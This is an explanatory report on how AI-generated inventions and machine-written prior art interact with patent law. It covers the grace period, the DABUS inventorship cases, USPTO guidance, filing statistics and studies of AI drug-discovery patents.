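# Automated patenting and machine-generated prior art: who could control technology when AI does the inventing

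## What are patents and prior art, and how could machines use them to control technology?

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention in one territory for up to twenty years. Governments grant this right in exchange for the inventor's public explanation of how the invention works. Prior art is everything the law counts as already known to the public when somebody applies for a patent, such as older patents, journal articles, manuals and websites. Nobody can patent what the prior art already contains.

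Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now propose inventions, draft the long documents that patent offices require, and write technical descriptions for publication, all at a small fraction of the former cost. A company could use such software to try to patent a whole field of technology, which this report calls automated patenting. Anyone could also publish so many descriptions that later applicants find little left to patent, which is called mass disclosure. Whether either plan would work depends on details of patent law, and most writing on the subject concerns United States law.

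### What a patent gives its owner

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tells first-time applicants that a patent gives its owner only the right to stop others from using an invention. It doesn't give the owner permission to use it, so a chemist who patents a better battery fluid may still need a licence from whoever holds the patent on the battery it goes into. An inventor who wants protection in Germany or China has to apply there, because a US patent has no effect outside the United States. The USPTO also doesn't enforce the patents it grants, so an owner who finds an infringer has to sue.

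A patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not do, determine how far the right reaches. The rest of the document, the specification, describes the invention. A claim might cover a lithium-ion cell whose electrolyte contains between 0.5 and 3 percent by weight of compound X. The claim's wording covers a rival's cell only if that cell has every element listed, so a cell with 6 percent of compound X falls outside it. Drafters therefore prefer claims with few elements and general terms, and add narrower ones as a fallback. But a broad claim is more likely to conflict with prior art, and the specification must disclose enough to justify its breadth.

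### The tests an invention must pass

Under Title 35 of the U.S. Code, a person may patent a new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter, or a useful improvement to one. Laws of nature and abstract ideas cannot be patented. Most machines easily meet the usefulness requirement. It has mattered more in chemistry and genetics, where a researcher can have a new molecule without knowing a use for it.

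To reject a patent claim for lack of novelty, an examiner must find a single earlier disclosure that contains every element of the claim. If the closest earlier article describes compound X at 0.2 percent, a claim covering 0.5 to 3 percent may well be novel.

A new invention may still be obvious, and to judge this the examiner can combine several documents. The test is whether it would have been obvious to the skilled person, a hypothetical ordinary practitioner of the field whom courts presume to know all the pertinent prior art. *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (Hattenbach and Glucoft, 2015) retells how one court pictured this. The judges imagined the inventor of a packaging machine working in his shop with every earlier reference hanging on the walls around him. He wants to hold his bags more securely, looks up, sees a design that puts a rod through holes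 in the bags, and copies it. No real person has read all the pertinent prior art, but the skilled person is presumed to know it, so a large quantity of machine-written text could matter a great deal if it counts as prior art.

How an inventor arrived at an idea doesn't affect whether it is too obvious to patent. Congress wrote this rule into the statute in 1952 so that inventions that took long work would be treated the same as those that came in a flash of genius. Hattenbach and Glucoft give the example of a reliable aerosol antiperspirant, which took a year of trying one solvent after another. They doubt that Congress was thinking of machines when it wrote the rule.

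The last test is enablement, which means the specification must describe the invention well enough that a skilled person can make and use it without undue experimentation. According to *The Enablement Requirement*, in the USPTO's manual for examiners, the purpose is to communicate the invention to the public in a meaningful way. The Supreme Court decided the classic case in 1895. Sawyer and Man had made light bulb filaments from carbonized paper and wood, but their patent claimed all "fibrous or textile material". Edison's lamp used bamboo, which is fibrous, and a lawsuit followed. The Court held the patent invalid because most fibrous materials do not work as filaments and the patent gave no guidance on finding the ones that do. Enablement also matters for prior art, because a document that names a thing without enabling anyone to make it cannot by itself destroy the novelty of a later claim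 to that thing.

### From filing to expiry

A provisional application is a cheap US patent filing that needs no formal claims. The USPTO does not examine it, and it holds the filing date for twelve months. A company that files one on January 1, 2027 loses that date unless, by January 1, 2028, it files a full application, known as a utility application, that refers back to the provisional one.

The full application is confidential at first. The USPTO publishes it promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date, which in this case means soon after July 1, 2028. Under the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, an applicant can prevent this publication by certifying that it will not file abroad in places that require publication at 18 months. Meanwhile, an examiner compares the claims with the prior art, and the applicant argues back or narrows the claims. If the USPTO grants the patent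 and the owner pays the maintenance fees, the patent runs until January 1, 2048. The twenty-year term is counted from the filing of the full application, so the provisional year does not shorten it.

Once the application is public, it generally counts as prior art against other applicants from its filing date, or from the provisional filing date if the provisional already described the invention. A rival who applied for the same thing in March 2027 can therefore be denied a patent because of a document that nobody outside the company could have read at the time.

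### When two people have the same idea

The United States used to award a disputed patent to whoever had invented first. For applications filed on or after March 16, 2013, the America Invents Act instead gives priority to the first inventor to file. Congress kept the grace period, under which an inventor's own publication does not count against an application the inventor files within one year of publishing.

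In the American system, an inventor who publishes first can win a patent over someone who files first. Suppose that in January Ana publishes an article describing an additive for battery fluids. Ben, who has never seen her article, invents the same additive and applies for a patent in March. Ana applies in December. Her article defeats Ben's application because it was public before he filed. It doesn't count against her own application because she filed within a year of publishing it. Ben's earlier filing doesn't block her either, because she had already publicly disclosed the additive. If the additive meets the other requirements for a patent, Ana gets it even though she filed nine months after Ben. Villasenor (2024), in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, suggests that "first-to-file-or-to-disclose" would be a better name for the American system.

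In most other countries, Ana could not patent her invention, because publication before filing bars a patent even when the inventor was the one who published. A company that cares about the European or Chinese market would normally file first and publish afterwards. The Paris Convention makes this easier by giving an applicant who files in one member country twelve months to file in the others and keep the original filing date.

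### Why a publication and a patent work so differently

A patent owner can sue a manufacturer and ask the court to stop production. Publishing an invention blocks later patent applications on it but doesn't stop anyone from making it. The person who publishes gives up control over the invention, unless they file for a US patent within the grace period, but also prevents latecomers from gaining control.

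In some respects publication is a stronger tool than a patent. It never expires, it needs no lawsuit, and a single posted text can count against applicants in most of the world. It also affects more of the neighbouring technology. Villasenor notes that an applicant can at best secure rights to what the application discloses, while a publication also blocks patents on whatever it makes obvious. But publication cannot block patents and applications with an earlier date, so publishing an additive does not free anyone from an older patent that already covers it. A published patent application can lead to a right to exclude and is also prior art against everyone who files later.

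Until recently people had to write all of this. Patent specifications commonly run to many thousands of words, and Villasenor argues that the patent system has always relied on the effort of writing them. He cites a 2021 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association, in which the median cost of preparing and filing a simple application, with ten pages of description and ten claims, was $7,500. Complex applications cost about $10,000, and each round of amendment and argument added $2,000 to $3,500. These costs make companies selective about which inventions they patent.

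Defensive publication, publishing an invention so that nobody can patent it, was cheaper than patenting but still took an engineer's time. The journal *Research Disclosure* has offered this service since 1960, mostly for inventions not worth the cost of a patent. IBM published so much there that it received its own section, and Hattenbach and Glucoft report that IBM's disclosures forced competitors to narrow their patent claims.

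De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2024), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, consider machines that do the inventing as well as the writing, at close to no cost. They point to a small precedent from the 1990s, when sequencing machines made it easy to read short fragments of DNA. Applicants filed on so many fragments that the USPTO estimated a single examiner would need more than 90 years to clear the queue. Other firms put fragments into the public domain to keep their own freedom to operate. The episode ended when the USPTO obtained a stricter reading of usefulness in the courts. Applicants then had to explain what the underlying gene did, which they could not learn from sequencing alone.

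### Ten thousand electrolyte additives

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 additives for battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge between a battery's electrodes. A small dose of the right additive can make a battery last longer. The system's owner can patent the additives, publish them or keep them secret.

If the owner patents the additives, a rival battery maker must buy a licence, find an additive outside the claims or wait for the patents to expire. If the owner publishes them, the rival may use any that no older patent covers, but can no longer patent them or their obvious variants. If the owner keeps them secret, the rival may still find the same additives through its own research and patent them.

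The owner might patent the fifty best of the 10,000 additives, publish several thousand close relatives so that no competitor can patent improvements around those fifty, and keep secret how to manufacture any of them cheaply. Secrecy has limits in this trade, because a competitor can buy a battery and analyse the liquid. In the past, most firms could not afford to patent everything, because preparing and filing 10,000 separate simple applications would have cost $75 million at the survey's median price. And if nobody knows how to synthesize an additive or whether it does anything, a patent on it may fail for lack of enablement or usefulness, and a publication that only names it may be weak prior art.

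Automated patenting and mass disclosure are the first two of these choices, made on a large scale. Filing many patents gives the filer a right to exclude others, field by field and country by country. A publisher of many descriptions prevents anyone from gaining that right. The publisher may oppose patents altogether (the website All Prior Art is an early attempt of this kind) or may only want to keep a market open for its own products.

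Villasenor describes how a company could use the American grace period to combine patenting with publishing prior art. The company trains an AI system on the patents and papers of one field and publishes a huge database of its output. It then uses AI to find the valuable parts of the database and applies for US patents on them within the year, while the database blocks everyone else from patenting them. He objects that the company would be claiming inventions that no person had thought of when the database went online. The scheme also fails if courts decline to treat such a database as prior art, and he thinks they should decline.

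### How the idea developed

In 2015, when the machines were much cruder, two patent litigators, Hattenbach and Glucoft, described a company called Cloem. Its software took a set of existing claims and replaced words with narrower terms, names of parts or opposites. This produced tens of thousands of new claims, many of them nonsense. A customer could file the good ones, or publish them all to "saturate the technical space" around its own patents or a competitor's.

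Hattenbach and Glucoft thought that some of this output deserved legal effect but much of it did not. They wanted courts to decide case by case whether a machine-generated text counted as prior art, based on its quality and whether people in the field would ever consult the place where it appeared. They expected most workable machine-written claims to be obvious because they would only slightly rearrange known parts, but saw no reason to refuse patents on the exceptions. Cloem's claims taught readers little because they came without a specification. The two lawyers correctly expected that complete machine-written specifications would become feasible.

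Other lawyers, including Yordy (2021) in *The Library of Babel for Prior Art*, took up the disclosure half of the problem. Glucoft responded to a USPTO consultation that opened in 2019 and urged new inventorship rules for a coming wave of inventions by computers. In April 2024 the USPTO published its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Among other things, the agency asked the public when the volume of machine-written prior art might become an undue barrier to patents, and whether that volume could make the prior art too hard to find.

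The law articles of 2024 consider far better machines and disagree about the main danger. Villasenor worries about text produced without human thought, whether in databases or in patent applications. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman assume that the inventions are real and good, but still see two risks. Owners of inventing machines might amass portfolios that discourage rivals or add to patent thickets, the overlapping sets of patents that a firm must license or avoid to sell one product. Or so much prior art might accumulate that hardly anyone can get a patent in some areas of technology. Both articles reason largely from doctrine, economic theory and older episodes. Villasenor, writing when GPT-4 was an advanced model, still expected patent attorneys to spend significant time on every application that led to a patent.

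## How far has automated patenting gone?

Filing figures for 2025 show no surge of machine-written patent applications in the United States, Europe or China. They don't rule out a smaller increase in a single field, and the drafting tools have kept improving since then.

People use the phrase "AI patent" for three different things, which causes a lot of confusion. It can mean a patent on AI technology, such as a new kind of neural network that engineers designed and a lawyer wrote up by hand. It can also mean an application that AI wrote, such as one a chatbot drafted for a hinge that a carpenter designed, or a patent on an invention that AI made, such as a molecule that a drug company's software proposed. Only the last two involve automated patenting, but the best-known statistics count only patents on AI technology.

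### Patents on AI technology

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* in July 2026. It gives a detailed count of patent families for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, computer code and the like. A patent family is the set of applications filed for one invention in different countries, so a company that files the same invention in five countries adds one family.

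WIPO found 37,808 newly published patent families in 2025, twice the 18,862 of 2024. More families were published in those two years than in the decade before them. About three quarters of these families list inventors in China. The United States came second in 2025 with about 4,380 families, and Japan third with 3,835. The largest owner since 2014 is the Japanese telecoms and investment group SoftBank, with 2,985 families, ahead of the Chinese companies Tencent (2,702), Ping An (2,240) and Baidu (1,902). Google's parent Alphabet leads the American companies with 1,083.

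IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data, counts patents on AI of every kind. Its *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports 107,279 grants worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. In the United States, though, AI grants have fallen about 7% since 2023. The firm's longer study, *Inventing AI* (2026), reports 209,518 AI applications worldwide in 2025. Samsung filed the most (2,162), followed by Huawei (1,822) and Google (1,672).

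WIPO and IFI disagree on the size of the field. WIPO counted over 435,000 patent families for all AI in 2025, about twice IFI's number of applications. Yet IFI classes 23% of its applications, or roughly 48,000, as generative AI, which is more than WIPO found in that category. IFI sorts patents with a list of keywords and classification codes, and a different list would give a different total.

Both counts go by an application's subject, not by how it was produced. They include a patent on a chatbot no matter who wrote it, but not one on a hinge that a chatbot described. WIPO attributes the recent rise to the research that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AI drafting may have contributed, but probably not much. Applications are usually published after 18 months, so one published in 2025 dates from between mid-2023 and mid-2024, when drafting tools were far weaker than they are now.

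Only about 9% of these patent families from 2025 extend to a second jurisdiction. WIPO attributes this to Chinese applicants filing mostly at home, and notes that recent portfolios may still expand abroad. Outside China, most of these filings therefore have much the same effect as defensive publication.

The companies that sell some of the strongest AI systems hardly patent. IFI CLAIMS found 35 OpenAI applications worldwide and 8 from Anthropic, and found no patents from DeepSeek or xAI. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, and OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively. These counts may omit recent filings by any of these companies, because most applications filed after June 2025 are still confidential.

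### SoftBank's three thousand applications

SoftBank owned almost no generative AI patents before 2023 and filed nearly 3,000 applications that year. The applications became public in 2025 and account for close to a sixth of that year's worldwide increase. Without them, Japan's total for 2025 would have been under 900.

The burst coincided with unusual enthusiasm from SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son. In the annual report of SoftBank Group (2023), he wrote that he had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months and talked with GPT-4 every day. *Masayoshi Son's inventor complex* (Dunn, 2023) reports that he told shareholders he was a "heavy user" of ChatGPT. SoftBank also held a competition for employees' ideas on using generative AI, which drew about 52,000 suggestions in ten days.

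This looks like automated patenting, but the evidence is circumstantial. In his letter in the annual report, Son doesn't mention patent applications. He presents the inventions as his own and says many came to him in his sleep. WIPO links the filings to SoftBank's broader turn towards AI but doesn't discuss how they were written.

SoftBank also did not need AI to file on this scale. At the median American price of $7,500 for a simple application, 3,000 applications would cost about $22 million. The group reported more than 5 trillion yen in cash and available credit at the time. Rich companies could always patent in bulk if they thought the patents were worth having, and cheaper drafting matters more for companies that could not afford to.

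### Applications that AI helped to write

Cloem, the claim-variation service that Hattenbach and Glucoft described in 2015, sold an early form of automated drafting that covered only the claims. Current tools draft the entire application.

AI may now draft patents as well as people do. In October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that AI was improving very quickly at drafting patents, and that experienced attorneys often preferred the AI drafts to human ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Both companies sell or promote AI, which is a reason for some caution, but in-house lawyers also have to deal with bad patents, so they have a reason to be picky. A blind reading can show whether a draft is clear and complete, but not whether the patent will hold up in court ten years later.

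An earlier comparison was less favorable to AI drafting. Chai, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications*, examined 80 patents written by people and 80 drafted by two AI tools. The human-written patents mostly had surface errors such as typos, while the AI-drafted ones had more structural faults, in which the text did not match the figures or a cross-reference led to the wrong place. For example, a description might call the pump part 12 when the drawing labels it 14.

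Faults of this kind can cause real trouble, but software can look for them. The checker that Chai and colleagues built for figures reached a balanced accuracy of about 91% against expert judgement. All three work for Patsnap, a company that sells patent software. A drafting tool with such a checker could correct many of its own mistakes before a lawyer read the draft.

It is much harder to establish how many applications AI has written than how good they are. Detectors, the obvious method, are less useful for patent claims. Many of them measure how easily a language model can predict each word of a text, since machine writing tends to be predictable, but claims written by people are predictable too. European law requires claims to be clear and concise, and lawyers meet that requirement with stock wording.

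*The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) tested three freely available AI-text detectors on 500 European telecoms patents and 500 machine-written counterparts. On individual claims, the best detector wrongly flagged 61% of the human-written text as machine-written, and the worst flagged 80%. Larger scoring models did not fix the problem, and the error rate was even higher in a further test on pharmaceuticals, organic chemistry and wind turbines. Banerjee also built a simple classifier from seven features of the language, which did better but still wrongly flagged 28% of the human text.

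An error rate of 28% is too high for sorting applications one by one. If machines wrote 1,000 out of 10,000 claims, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,500 of the 9,000 human-written ones. Even if it caught every machine-written claim, most of the claims it flagged would be human-written.

Researchers can still estimate how common machine writing is without identifying individual machine-written documents, by working out what mixture of human and machine text best explains a large collection as a whole. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a 2024 study that did this for peer reviews written for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. The study found that AI had probably written or heavily modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. Others have since made informal estimates for court opinions, clinical trial registries and company earnings calls.

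The same method could be applied to patents, but nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate yet. It may also be less informative there, because the informal analyses found little sign of AI in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which are formal legal documents like patents. The lawyers who write those filings may avoid AI, or the style may hide it.

### Molecules that AI found

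Researchers have looked most directly at patents on AI-made inventions in drug discovery. The law does not require a drug company to say how it found a compound, so a search of the patent text misses most cases. The law professors Freilich and Rai (2025) looked at the patents' owners instead in *What patents on AI-derived drugs reveal*, a study in *Science*. *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?*, a critical reply on the legal blog IPKat, describes their method and results.

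Freilich and Rai compared how much testing was reported in patents from AI drug developers and from other companies. They started with more than 100 companies that market themselves as exclusively AI drug developers and examined 77 of those companies' granted patents on small-molecule compounds, the type of chemical in most pills. They matched each one with a randomly chosen compound patent from a company outside the AI group. The patents in each pair had the same law firm, owners in the same USPTO size class, and priority dates no more than two years apart.

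| What the patent reports | AI drug companies | Other drug companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any experiment in living animals | 23% of patents | 47% of patents |
| Compounds tested in living animals, on average | 0.8 per patent | 3.1 per patent |
| Any test of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, or of its toxicity | 12% of patents | 26% of patents |
| A specific formulation of the drug | 1% of patents | 14% of patents |

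Freilich and Rai fear that such patents will leave promising drugs undeveloped. Once an AI company holds a patent on a molecule, other companies have less reason to work on it. The owner usually needs a larger partner to pay for clinical trials, and partners tend to want more evidence than these patents contain. If the owner finds no partner, the molecule sits unused while the patent runs. Freilich and Rai therefore suggest stricter requirements for patentability.

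The blog IPKat correctly points out that a patent doesn't need animal data to be valid, and that more than half of the conventional patents in the sample had none either. But a valid patent on a barely tested molecule can still deter rivals as well as any other. IPKat also argues that a company that only wanted to block a field could publish its molecules and save the cost of patenting. But publishing wouldn't let the company sue anyone or charge for a licence, so a company that hoped to profit from blocking would still want the patent.

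Other parts of the reply are stronger. Small biotech companies have long filed early to attract investors, while large pharmaceutical companies wait to get more years of protection on the market. Matching companies by size only partly corrects for this, because the USPTO's "small" class can include both a start-up with ten employees and a company with four hundred. A potential partner will also ask to see unpublished results. The table therefore measures what the companies disclosed, which may be much less than what they tested.

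The comparison group also has a problem, which Freilich and Rai acknowledge. Many conventional drug companies use AI without saying so. If their patents also cover molecules that AI found, the study compares companies that advertise their AI with companies that don't, and may understate the difference AI makes.

The number of patents in the study gives little sign of automated patenting. More than 100 companies had 77 patents between them, an average of less than one each. The AI companies also listed about as many compounds per patent as the others, which IPKat takes to mean that they were equally selective. They do not seem to have tried to cover large areas of chemistry.

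All of these patents date from before AI drafting tools spread, so later patents could look different. Freilich and Rai expect the tools to encourage even earlier filing on even less evidence. IPKat answers that drug development is expensive and a company doing it gains nothing from patenting random lists of molecules. That seems right for a company that plans to sell drugs, but is less clear for one that could license its patents to others.

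### Total filings

Total patent filings in the United States have not jumped, which suggests that AI has not yet made patenting cheap enough to change what companies do. John Squires, the director of the USPTO, said in written testimony in March 2026 that the agency had received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal year 2025 (Squires, 2026). That was 2% more than the year before, and the backlog of unexamined applications shrank.

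Other counts of American filings give different totals but show no surge either. IFI CLAIMS recorded only 393,344 applications in 2025, down 8.6%, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. Its total probably differs because IFI counts applications when they become public, so its 2025 figure mostly reflects filings from 2023 and 2024. The firm noted in its *IFI spring newsletter 2026* (2026) that the fall followed a record year and that it was too early to call it a lasting change.

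Europe looks much the same. The European Patent Office received a record 201,974 applications in 2025, but this was only a little over 1% more than the previous year, according to its *Demand for European patents exceeds 200 000 for first time* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that pharmaceutical applications there fell by about 6% and biotechnology applications by 3%. A wave of machine-made drug patents would have raised both numbers.

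China receives far more patent applications than any other country. It received about 1.93 million in 2025, according to preliminary figures in *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (IP5 Offices, 2026), a joint publication of the five largest patent offices. But the growth began long before language models could draft applications. The Chinese office has received more than a million a year since 2015, and WIPO's *Patents highlights* shows the total approaching two million in 2024.

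Japan may be an exception. The five offices' preliminary data appear to put its 2025 filings at 358,317, which would be about 17% more than the 306,855 that WIPO gives for 2024. SoftBank's known burst of filings dates from 2023, so it can't explain the rise. A jump of that size is unusual in a mature patent system and deserves a closer look if the final statistics confirm it. AI drafting is one of several possible causes.

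International applications are a better guide to whether anyone is trying to control a technology worldwide. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, a single application keeps open the option of seeking patents in most countries. According to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026), applicants filed about 275,900 of these in 2025, 0.7% more than in 2024, and growth since 2020 has averaged 0.1% a year.

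National totals can hide a surge in one field, though. If one company had filed on all 10,000 of the electrolyte additives imagined earlier, it would have added about 2% to American filings in 2025, roughly as much as the year's actual growth. Battery makers would have noticed at once, but the national total would have looked ordinary. Tracking individual fields and applicants would therefore give better early warning of automated patenting.

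Even then, the warning would come late. If a company first filed thousands of applications in October 2026, outsiders normally couldn't read them until about April 2028.

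## Who can own an invention that an AI made?

In US law, a patent initially belongs to the inventor, who must be human. Employers and customers get their rights from that person by contract. If no human invented something, nobody holds the initial right, so nobody else can acquire it. Strictly applied, this rule would end automated patenting. In practice it prevents much less, mainly because patent offices hardly ever ask how an invention was made.

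### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS. He says it invented two products on its own: a food container with a fractal surface that makes it easier to stack, and a flashing light that attracts attention in emergencies. In July 2019 he filed two US patent applications that named DABUS as the only inventor. According to the trade magazine R&D World, he argued that he had contributed nothing to the conception, and that naming himself as the inventor would have been a false statement to the government.

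The USPTO refused the applications, and in 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The patent statute calls inventors "individuals", and the Supreme Court has held that this word normally means human beings. In April 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

Thaler also lost in most other places where he applied, including the European Patent Office, the United Kingdom, Canada, China and South Korea. An Australian judge ruled in his favor in 2021, but an appeals court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent, though its office does not examine whether an invention deserves one.

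Courts in Germany and Switzerland have accepted that a human can be named as the inventor when an AI produced the invention. Germany's Federal Patent Court let Thaler's application go ahead with him as the inventor "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention", and the country's highest civil court upheld this in 2024. Thaler complained to R&D World that nobody had asked him whether the wording was correct. In June 2025, a Swiss court accepted that a human could be the inventor if he supplied the training data, influenced the AI's processing and recognized that the output was patentable.

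The DABUS rulings have limited reach because Thaler insisted that no human had contributed, which hardly any other applicant does. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, point out that most courts never considered whether he could have had his patents by naming himself as the inventor. The UK Supreme Court remarked in 2023 that the result might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as his tool. A company that wants patents on machine-made inventions will name an employee as the inventor.

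### How much must the human do?

The USPTO has given two different answers to this question in less than two years. In February 2024 it adopted the test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which courts use to decide whether several people invented something together. Each joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what the field already knows. The USPTO applied this test to the human as if the AI were the other inventor.

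Rai's *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* describes when a person who uses AI could qualify as an inventor. Someone who only presented a problem to an AI system might not qualify, but someone who constructed a prompt to draw out a particular solution could, as could someone who improved the output through further experiments. In one of the patent office's examples, an AI proposed the structure of a cancer drug and two scientists improved it in the laboratory, which made both scientists inventors.

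In November 2025 the USPTO replaced this guidance with a shorter version that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. A tool can't be a joint inventor, so the agency no longer weighs the human's contribution against the machine's, and it uses the *Pannu* test only when several humans worked together. It still asks whether a human conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, clear enough that a skilled person could build it without extensive research. Shchetynin and colleagues explain that the agency relied on older court decisions that let inventors use the "services, ideas, and aid of others".

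A recent experiment shows how hard this standard could be to apply. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed more than 36,000 experiments in protein synthesis over six months. The resulting recipe cost 40% less than the previous benchmark. R&D World reports that GPT-5 proposed the main saving, a swap of one reagent, before it had access to the internet or to the preprint behind the benchmark. Ginkgo's scientists improved the quality of the reagents and made decisions that the model couldn't. Nobody filed a patent, but if Ginkgo had claimed the recipe, its scientists might have passed the 2024 test because of their other contributions. Under the 2025 guidance, one or more of them would have to have conceived the complete recipe, but its most important element first appeared in GPT-5's output.

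A scientist who reads the AI's output then has the idea in mind, but it is unclear whether that counts as conceiving it. If it does, anyone who understands the output can be an inventor, and the rule excludes almost nobody. If conceiving an idea means coming up with it, many AI-assisted inventions have no inventor. Courts have long held that a person who learns of an invention from somebody else did not invent it, but in those cases another human had always invented it.

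The USPTO can't settle this question on its own. Rai notes that the agency can't make binding rules about what makes a patent valid, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes. A court could therefore strike down a patent years after the USPTO granted it under the 2025 guidance.

### Nobody has to mention the AI

Applicants name the inventors themselves, and patent offices mostly accept the names they give. According to Shchetynin and colleagues, the European Patent Office checks that the named inventor is human but not that this person invented anything. Under the 2024 guidance, US examiners were supposed to inquire when they had reasonable grounds for doubt, but Rai was unsure that they would have the time or inclination. The usual safeguard is that a colleague who was left off the application can go to court to be added, which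 an AI system can't do.

To measure how much applicants volunteer about their use of AI, Rai and her team identified 40 "AI-native" drug companies, mostly from marketing that suggested they relied exclusively on AI to find drugs. The team read these companies' US patents and set aside the ones on software. As of December 2023, this left 135 patents on molecules, uses of molecules and similar results that AI had probably helped to produce. Only 4 mentioned any use of AI. The patents on molecules generally went straight from a biological target to a family of molecules that was supposed to act on it.

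Insilico Medicine, one of these companies, has a drug for a lung disease in mid-stage clinical trials. In 2024 it published a journal article explaining how one of its AI platforms picked the biological target and another generated the molecules. The company's patent on the molecule, first filed in 2019, does not include this explanation.

The figures show that examiners can't pick out machine-made inventions by reading the applications. But the silence doesn't prove that these companies broke a rule or that their patents name the wrong people. Rai also read 50 randomly chosen drug patents from an older dataset and found only a little more in them about how the chemists had made their discoveries. Some companies may exaggerate their use of AI to impress investors. And chemists who chose, altered and tested the molecules may well be inventors under either version of the guidance.

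Applicants have reasons not to disclose how they used AI. Several AI drug companies told the USPTO that they should not have to describe how they found a product. They cited the 1952 rule that the manner of invention doesn't affect patentability, and warned that examiners who knew the method would be tempted to call the result obvious in hindsight. Other critics have argued that disclosure could cast doubt on the human inventorship of any application that used AI. Their objection suggests that many applicants aren't sure they would pass the inventorship test.

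The rule has more force in court. A company accused of infringing a patent can argue that the named inventors didn't conceive the invention, and can demand their emails, notebooks and logs of AI sessions. Rai expects any savvy defendant to try this if the patent's owner has advertised its use of AI. The defendant must prove its argument by clear and convincing evidence, as with any challenge to a granted patent in a US district court.

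But most patents never get that far. A rival deciding whether to enter a market sees patents with human names on them, and to invalidate 500 of them on this ground, it would have to show for each one that nobody at the company had conceived the invention. The rule probably deters the crudest schemes most. Inventors must sign a declaration, and knowingly signing a false one is a crime, so an employee would take a real risk by claiming to have conceived 10,000 battery additives he had never read about.

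### The trap for honest applicants

In an August 2026 law review article, lawyers at the patent firm Sterne Kessler argue that the human-inventor rule could destroy patents whose owners did nothing wrong.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a new antibiotic. The AI designs the core of the molecule, and the chemist adds a side chain that makes it safe. If a human colleague had designed the core, the chemist would have to name that colleague as a joint inventor. A patent that leaves out a joint inventor is invalid, but the owner can usually save it by adding the missing name. Here there is no human co-inventor to add, so if a court decides that the chemist conceived only part of the molecule, the patent is invalid and the owner can't correct it.

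The Sterne Kessler lawyers criticize the 2025 guidance for confusing the question of who conceived an invention with the question of whom an applicant can legally name as an inventor. Because applicants can't name an AI, the USPTO concludes that "there is no joint inventorship question to analyze". The lawyers say a court could still find that the human didn't conceive the whole invention. They expect companies to respond by keeping more discoveries secret and investing less in new drugs.

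Whether the trap is real depends on how far courts accept the comparison of AI with tools. If they accept it fully, the chemist counts as having conceived the whole molecule with some help, and her patent is safe. But the older decisions only partly support the USPTO. They let inventors use other people's ideas while perfecting an invention, which assumes that the inventor already had an invention to perfect. They therefore apply much better to a chemist who asks an AI how to improve her own molecule than to one who asks it for a molecule.

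Sterne Kessler proposes letting companies file as owners without naming an inventor. This would protect the honest chemist, but it would also remove the only legal test of whether a person was involved. The firm works for patent applicants, who would gain from the change.

A company that says nothing about its AI is currently unlikely to face questions, while one that publishes a full account of its methods gives anyone it later sues evidence to use against it. The rule therefore discourages people from describing automated invention more than from doing it.

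Nobody can say how large the risk is, because courts have hardly ruled on inventions that humans and AI made together. Shchetynin and colleagues propose using test cases to get such rulings. Companies, universities, patent offices and others would select cases that reflect how researchers use AI, and courts or patent offices would decide whether the human contribution in each was enough.

Patent offices seem more promising for this plan than courts, because American federal courts decide only genuine disputes and would probably throw out a lawsuit that both sides had staged. The usefulness of a test case also depends heavily on the facts chosen. In the DABUS test cases, Thaler denied any human role, so years of litigation in many countries produced little guidance for people who use AI as an assistant.

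### The developer or the user

Most companies will invent with a model they rent from somebody else. If a battery maker finds an additive using a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the standard contracts favor the battery maker. In early 2026, OpenAI's terms stated that the user owns the output and transferred to the user any rights OpenAI might have in it. Anthropic's commercial terms were similar, and Google said it would not claim ownership of what its models generated for users.

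A user can own a model's output without owning the invention it describes. OpenAI and Google both warn that other users may receive similar output. If two battery makers got the same additive from the same model, each would own its answer, but normally only the first to file could patent the additive. The ownership clauses also don't stop an AI developer from running a similar search for itself.

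A developer might also claim a share of the patent by arguing that its engineers were joint inventors. The 2024 guidance gave this argument some support by allowing that a person who designs an AI system to solve a specific problem might be an inventor of what the system produces. In the USPTO's example, the designers of a neural network for optimizing drug molecules qualified as inventors of a molecule it generated. Rai would not extend this to the creators of general-purpose models, however powerful. The argument looks weaker still under the 2025 guidance, because engineers who build a model normally do not have in mind the particular molecule a customer will find with it.

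If a court did accept the argument, a developer with a share in the additive patent could license it to the battery maker's competitors, because each joint owner of a US patent can license it without asking the others. The standard terms should prevent this, since they give the developer's rights to the customer. The makers of specialized drug-design systems have a better claim to be inventors and can negotiate different terms.

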